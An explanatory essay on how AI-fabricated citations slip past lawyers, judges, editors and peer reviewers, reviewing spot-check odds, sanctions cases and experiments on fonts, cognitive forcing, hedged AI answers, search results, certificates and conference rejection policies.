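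The NeurIPS board said in a statement that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, as Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The statement doesn't include the number of references they flagged. Submissions to the main research track rose by about 75%, from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, which left reviewers less time for each paper.

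A more specific warning seems to work better. In a recent study at Boston University, researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the students then checked its summaries significantly more often. The warning did not significantly change how often they checked its mathematics, partly because some already trusted it with numbers.

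Some lawyers have continued to file invented cases even after a personal warning. According to the same article, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 who had learned that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent. He promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. He already had good reason to be suspicious, so the convincing appearance of the new citations probably doesn't explain why he didn't check them. LoDuca, Cranford and Mason said they had read their filings for flow, grammar or typing errors. They were all checking their own side's work and may have assumed that a colleague had already verified the cases.

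### Evidence that appearance persuades

The clearest example of a reader persuaded by invented authorities is the special master in *Lacey v. State Farm*, whom a judge had appointed to handle part of the case. He was deciding whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret, and in particular whether he should inspect some of them privately. The plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief on that question, and the authorities in it persuaded him until he looked them up.

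A 2025 order in the Central District of California found about nine errors among a brief's 27 legal citations, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The lawyers' declarations supported this count.

This shows that invented cases can convince an experienced reader, but he still checked them. He would have had less reason to open them if they had seemed weak or irrelevant. A judge will probably want to read a case that decides the question before the court, so the tailored summaries that make invented cases attractive can also help to expose them there.

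In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court did not catch fabricated citations. Nimat Shahid asked the court to reopen the case because, she said, she had not been properly notified of the lawsuit. The court refused in an order that relied on cases that do not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out that order and sent the case back for a new hearing (Watkins, 2025). It also fined the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, for a frivolous motion.

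The case proves that invented cases can get into a court's own decision, but it is weak evidence of how they get there. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer. The order would be the same whether the judge read the invented cases and found them convincing or signed without reading the citations.

Cases like *Lacey* are also more likely to be discovered than cases like *Shahid*. Special masters and judges who look up a case and find nothing may say so in an order. A judge who finds an invented case convincing and never looks it up won't know it was invented. The published record therefore underrepresents successful deception, and reading more sanctions orders won't correct this.

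### What a spot check finds

A reviewer who does want to check may not have time to look up everything. In a list of *n* references with two fakes, the chance that *k* random look-ups find at least one is

1 − ((*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The table gives the result for a typical affected paper and for three court filings. It covers only sources that do not exist, and it assumes that a reader who looks one up will recognise it as fake.

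| Document | One check | Five checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with 2 fakes among 50 references | 4% | 19% | 36% |
| *Lacey* brief, 2 among 27 | 7% | 34% | 61% |
| *Flycatcher* brief, 14 among 60 | 23% | 75% | 95% |
| Housing Authority brief, 1 among about 58 | 2% | 9% | 17% |

Spot checks are good at finding documents with many fakes, but most affected papers have only one or two. If two of a paper's 50 references are fake, a reader would need to check 15 at random for an even chance of catching at least one. A 90% chance would take 34 checks, and at that point it would be simpler to check all 50.

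More reviewers help only if they all check the references. If four people each looked up five references at random in a paper with 50 references and two fakes, they would find at least one fake 57% of the time, or 64% if they avoided checking the same ones. If they divided the list, they could cover every reference with 12 or 13 look-ups each. Ansari argues that the number of submissions makes it practically impossible to verify every citation in detail. That may be true for reading the sources, but if each look-up took about a minute, four reviewers could confirm that the sources exist in under 15 minutes each.

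Careful readers also choose which sources to look up rather than sampling at random, and a good choice can improve their chance of finding a fabricated one. A lawyer who began with the most useful unfamiliar case in the Housing Authority's brief would probably have found the invented Mack v. Anderson on the first try, compared with a 2% chance for a random pick.

This method works less well in scholarly papers, where a fake reference may support a minor point in the introduction. Readers of those papers might do better to check the newest references first, since models make more mistakes with recent work.

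### Who notices, and what tips them off

People who know a field can find an invented source suspicious even when its format is perfect. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report containing invented references. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her usual field. He alerted the press, and Ansari puts the firm's eventual refund at 98,000 Australian dollars. Similarly, Guillaume Cabanac noticed the false reference in the dental journal because it credited him with a publication that didn't exist.

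Both men noticed a conflict with what they knew, which is one of Levine's triggers. Recognising a name does not always have this effect. A familiar author may reassure a reader who knows a little about the subject, even when the same reference might seem absurd to someone who knows the author's work well.

Journal editors can't rely on knowledge of this kind, because they receive papers on too many subjects. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism checker, which compares the references in each paper with published bibliographies. A genuine reference should match the same entry in other papers, so she looks up by hand any that have an odd or partial match. She had not done this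 before 2025. She does not allow papers with fake references to be resubmitted.

Johnston's results suggest that fakes were getting past editors who did not look for them, although one month at one journal is a small sample. For 25 papers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 35%. The publisher Frontiers reports possible reference problems in about 5% of the manuscripts it screens, and some of those turn out to be harmless. Political economy may be worse affected than other subjects, or Johnston may catch more.

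Publishers do stop some papers with fabricated references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI says his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which Naddaf and Quill take as a sign that publishers catch many of them. But most of the fabricated references in Zhao and colleagues' bioRxiv sample were still there after journal publication. Both findings could hold if journals often reject papers with fakes but seldom remove the fakes from papers they accept. Reviewers may not have noticed the fakes in the papers they rejected, since weak papers may contain more of them.

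In court, opposing lawyers have often been the first to notice invented citations. They usually look up the cases cited against their client so they can respond to them, and can discover that one is missing without suspecting it beforehand. Avianca's lawyers, the Alabama prisoner's lawyers and the lawyer for the Chicago families all reported invented cases this way. In *Flycatcher*, a repeated introduction also raised suspicion, as did a file name in *Farris*.

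These people were using the source, knew its supposed author, or had seen something odd elsewhere in the document. None of them started by noticing a flaw in the citation itself. Opposing lawyers are also an unreliable safeguard, since those in the Arizona disability case and *Lifetime Well* missed most of what the judges found.

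## Can readers be slowed down enough to check?

Opposing lawyers find invented cases because they have to open the cases anyway. Most other reviewers would need to be given a reason to. Researchers have tried making text harder to read, delaying a machine's answer, and adding words of doubt to the answer. Courts and conferences have relied more on rules and penalties.

### Harder print

If easy reading makes a claim feel true, hard reading might make people more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and three colleagues tested this idea, known as disfluency, with three short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though it seems to cost 10.

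Forty Princeton students worked on a set of problems, half the students reading them in a normal font and half in one that was hard to read. Those with the hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, and the others solved 1.90. Alter and colleagues suggested that students had mistaken the effort of reading for a sign that the problems were difficult, and so thought harder.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. About 70% of the participants came from one online experiment, but the result was much the same when the researchers counted each experiment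 as a single observation. None of the 16 repeats found a significant benefit.

The original result came entirely from one problem, about machines that make widgets. Of the 20 students who read it in the normal font, 16 got it wrong, although half of a larger Princeton sample solved it. If half of all Princeton students can solve it, a group of 20 would do that badly only about 0.6% of the time. That is rare, but it is easier to believe than an effect that did not appear in 16 other experiments. Alter and two colleagues later proposed that hard-to-read fonts help only very able people. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this among Yale students or among people with high scores on an intelligence test.

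A hard-to-read font slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but the extra time didn't improve their answers. There is better evidence that such fonts help people remember what they read.

Noticing the error in a trick question is closer to spotting a false reference. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer without noticing that the story is about Noah. Moses fits the setting, much as a real judge from the wrong court did in Varghese. Two other researchers reported that a hard-to-read font helped people notice the error, but Meyer and Frederick could not reproduce the result.

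Even a font that did slow readers down would be of limited use to a reviewer. A student can solve the bat-and-ball problem by thinking longer, but a reviewer has to look up 925 F.3d 1339 to discover that it belongs to a different case.

The idea remains popular. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read fonts to help users find errors in AI transcripts. The article cites a 2009 review paper for this claim, but Collins reports that the paper says nothing about fonts improving accuracy. He also notes that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed to reproduce another of the 2007 experiments, on logic puzzles. By November 2025, other works had cited the 2007 paper 1,442 times and the two main papers disputing it 349 and 139 times.

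### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is more direct than a hard-to-read font because it makes people think or act before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 American online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

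In one design, participants chose their own swap first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence figure when it was low. Another group had no AI.

The table covers only the meals that the AI got wrong. It combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly from one another.

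| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing made people less likely to accept a wrong ingredient, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also brought no overall gain, as participants picked the right ingredient for 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% without it. Those with forcing did better on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, so they must have done slightly worse on the rest, at roughly 67% against 72%, evidently because some of them rejected good advice.

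Needless doubt does less harm with references, because a reviewer who doubts a genuine case loses only a minute looking it up. The participants couldn't look anything up, so needless doubt led some of them to wrong answers.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys hard thinking. High scorers trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, but got more whole swaps right when the AI was wrong (11%, up from 2%). Low scorers improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

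The researchers concluded that such designs might widen the gap between the two groups. This is possible, but the gains differ by only six percentage points, with a standard error of about four if the four averages are independent. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient. High scorers improved from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%.

### Answers that express doubt

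Several trials with language models have tested gentler measures. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

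The table shows how often participants gave the right answer themselves.

| What participants saw | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI that never hedged | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 83.1% |

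People resisted wrong answers better when the AI hedged, but those without AI still resisted them best. People whose AI hedged some answers did no worse on the unhedged wrong ones than people whose AI never hedged, so there is no evidence in these figures that hedging some answers makes the others look safer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a hedge's wording matters, because only one of the two hedges, first-person doubt, significantly raised overall accuracy (from 63.9% to 72.8%). This is weak evidence, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedges when they were compared directly. First-person doubt did make people less willing to use the system again.

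The AI's largest effect was on checking. People without it reported searching the internet for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people whose AI never hedged. People whose AI hedged in the first person reported searching for 34% of questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. The hedges did not significantly change how often participants opened the sources linked in the answers.

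Sohn, Hong and Park found a much larger effect, though in a much smaller study, published as the 2025 workshop paper *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Six people answered trivia questions with a chatbot whose citations either supported its answers or led to unrelated pages. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with a mismatched one.

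The pilot does little more than suggest that hedging prompts checking. The researchers ran no significance tests. They report that hedging reduced acceptance more when the citation was mismatched, but the difference amounts to two answers out of 60. The totals also imply that, when participants had not opened the source, they accepted almost every answer with a mismatched citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is odd, because participants who hadn't opened the source had no way to know whether it matched.

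Hedging is also limited because it reaches only the person using the chatbot. Once a lawyer copies an invented citation into a brief, the partner, the opponent and the judge see it without the hedge.

### Search results beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave readers evidence instead of prompting them to doubt. They showed 560 Americans nine answers from language models, some accurate, some slightly false and some absurd. For a question about swallowing gum, the slightly false answer was that gum can often block the intestines, and the absurd one was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

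One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results beside each one. A third group had to run their own search and upload a screenshot of the results, a form of cognitive forcing. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Group | Accurate answers | Slightly false | Absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
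| Had to search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results about doubled the gap between participants' ratings of accurate and slightly false answers, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when participants searched themselves. Both groups marked down false answers equally well, so seeing the information seems to have mattered more than the effort of finding it. Searching did make people rate accurate answers higher and feel more confident in their ratings.

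Participants with search results still rated the slightly false answers above the middle of the scale. They also thought less of the language model, which gives companies a reason not to offer the feature. In earlier work, Nahar and colleagues found that warnings also helped people tell false answers from accurate ones.

These results may not apply to invented cases. More than 90% of the search results in the experiment contained a correct answer, which readers could compare with the false one. A search for an invented case may return nothing, or a real case with a similar name, as Feldman's search for Himmelstein did.

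### Copies and certificates

Hard-to-read fonts and hedged wording are meant to change how people read, but they don't require anyone to check a citation. Courts can require an action, such as attaching a copy of every cited case.

Castel's order for copies in *Mata* produced the text that showed Varghese was fake, but the lawyers had taken that text from ChatGPT. A rule requiring copies would therefore need to specify that they come from a court or a legal database. The lawyer would then have to find the case, and the judge could read it without searching. This would help most with unpublished rulings.

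Federal appeals courts already require lawyers to attach some rulings, but only those missing from publicly accessible databases, which include commercial services such as Westlaw. A fake ruling with an invented Westlaw number appears to be in one of these databases, so the rule misses many of the fakes that are hardest to check. Attaching a real case also doesn't prove that the lawyer has read it.

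Some courts have tried to fill that gap with certificates. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate that year and dropped the plan in 2024. One objection is that a lawyer's signature on a federal filing already serves as a certificate, and LoDuca signed without checking.

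People also sign routine forms without thinking. The Arizona lawyer confirmed that she had received a bulletin on invented cases and then cited some anyway, and Lindsay's assurance that she had checked by hand was no more reliable.

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that what people say about checking sources can differ greatly from what they do. Participants opened a linked source for about a third of the questions, but for about two thirds they said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer". The participants were online workers who faced no penalty for a careless report, so lawyers may be more accurate. A certificate would be harder to sign without opening the case if it asked for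 something only the case contains, such as the sentence that supports the point.

It is unclear whether copies or certificates have reduced the number of invented cases. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, but better tools or sanctions could explain that. Many federal districts assign cases to judges at random, so if only some judges in a district required certificates, researchers could test the effect by running every brief through a citation checker and comparing the two groups. If 1% of briefs normally contained an invented case and certificates halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

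### Rejecting papers for fake references

Conferences have begun to punish authors for citing sources that do not exist. In 2026, the programme chairs of ACL, the main annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, announced that they were rejecting more than 100 accepted papers for this reason. Software flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and senior organisers then confirmed by hand that the sources did not exist. Authors who still wanted to publish the work had to resubmit it through the normal process.

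Reviewers had already found many nonexistent references in submissions, and the organisers had rejected those papers too. So some reviewers at AI conferences look at reference lists, although Ansari's placeholders suggest that many don't. Either reviewers missed the nonexistent references in the 100 papers, or the papers' authors added them after review.

The penalty applies whether a person or a language model invented the reference, but it doesn't cover citations of real papers that don't support the claim. ACL gave no figures for earlier years or for the total number of papers it checked, so its statement doesn't show whether the policy deters anyone. The conference had already told authors that every citation must refer to a real work.

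A penalty should persuade an author to check the references if

*p* × *d* × *S* > *c*,

where *p* is the author's estimate of the chance that the list contains a fake, *d* the chance that the organisers would find it, *S* the cost of rejection and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose an author thinks there is a 1% chance of a fake, the organisers find half of all fakes, and rejection would waste 200 hours of work. The expected loss is 60 minutes, slightly more than the 50 minutes needed to look up 50 references. If the organisers found only a tenth of the fakes, the expected loss would be 12 minutes, and checking would not seem worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rate of detection matters as much as the penalty.

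In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* (2026), an ABA Journal column, Garner, an American writer on legal style, compares sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only while the cameras keep catching people. He thinks fear of sanctions may get lawyers to confirm that cases exist, and that some will then read them. But he expects the errors that survive to be older kinds, such as citing a real case for more than it held. Courts find those harder to detect, so *d* is lower for them.

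### Checking at work

Guido Calabresi, a judge on the Second Circuit, has his law clerks check the citations in every brief before he reads the arguments. According to Garner, the clerks grade each authority on whether the brief quotes it accurately and whether it supports the claim. This is a form of cognitive forcing, because the check comes before good prose or a neat argument can persuade the judge. It also gives specific people the job of checking, but most lawyers and peer reviewers don't have clerks to do it.

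Calabresi's practice might work very well, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Garner writes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations, and that firms have little reason to publicise habits they changed after an embarrassment. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often lawyers, editors or peer reviewers open the sources cited in documents they review at work.

MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a study in which Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT and a team at the consulting firm Accenture gave employees a writing task with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. With moderate highlighting, employees found more errors than they did with none, without taking much longer (MIT Sloan). Li and Aral's coloured highlighting had lowered people's trust in AI answers, and this study suggests that highlighting can also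 help people find mistakes. But the employees checked the text's content, not its references, and the method helps only when the software marks the right passages.

If a law firm's research service recorded which opinions each lawyer opened, the firm could measure checking without an experiment. It could calculate the share of cases cited in its briefs that nobody had opened before filing, then repeat the calculation after introducing a new rule. The records would miss cases that lawyers read elsewhere and wouldn't show whether lawyers read the opinions they opened, but they would still be better evidence of checking than a signed certificate.
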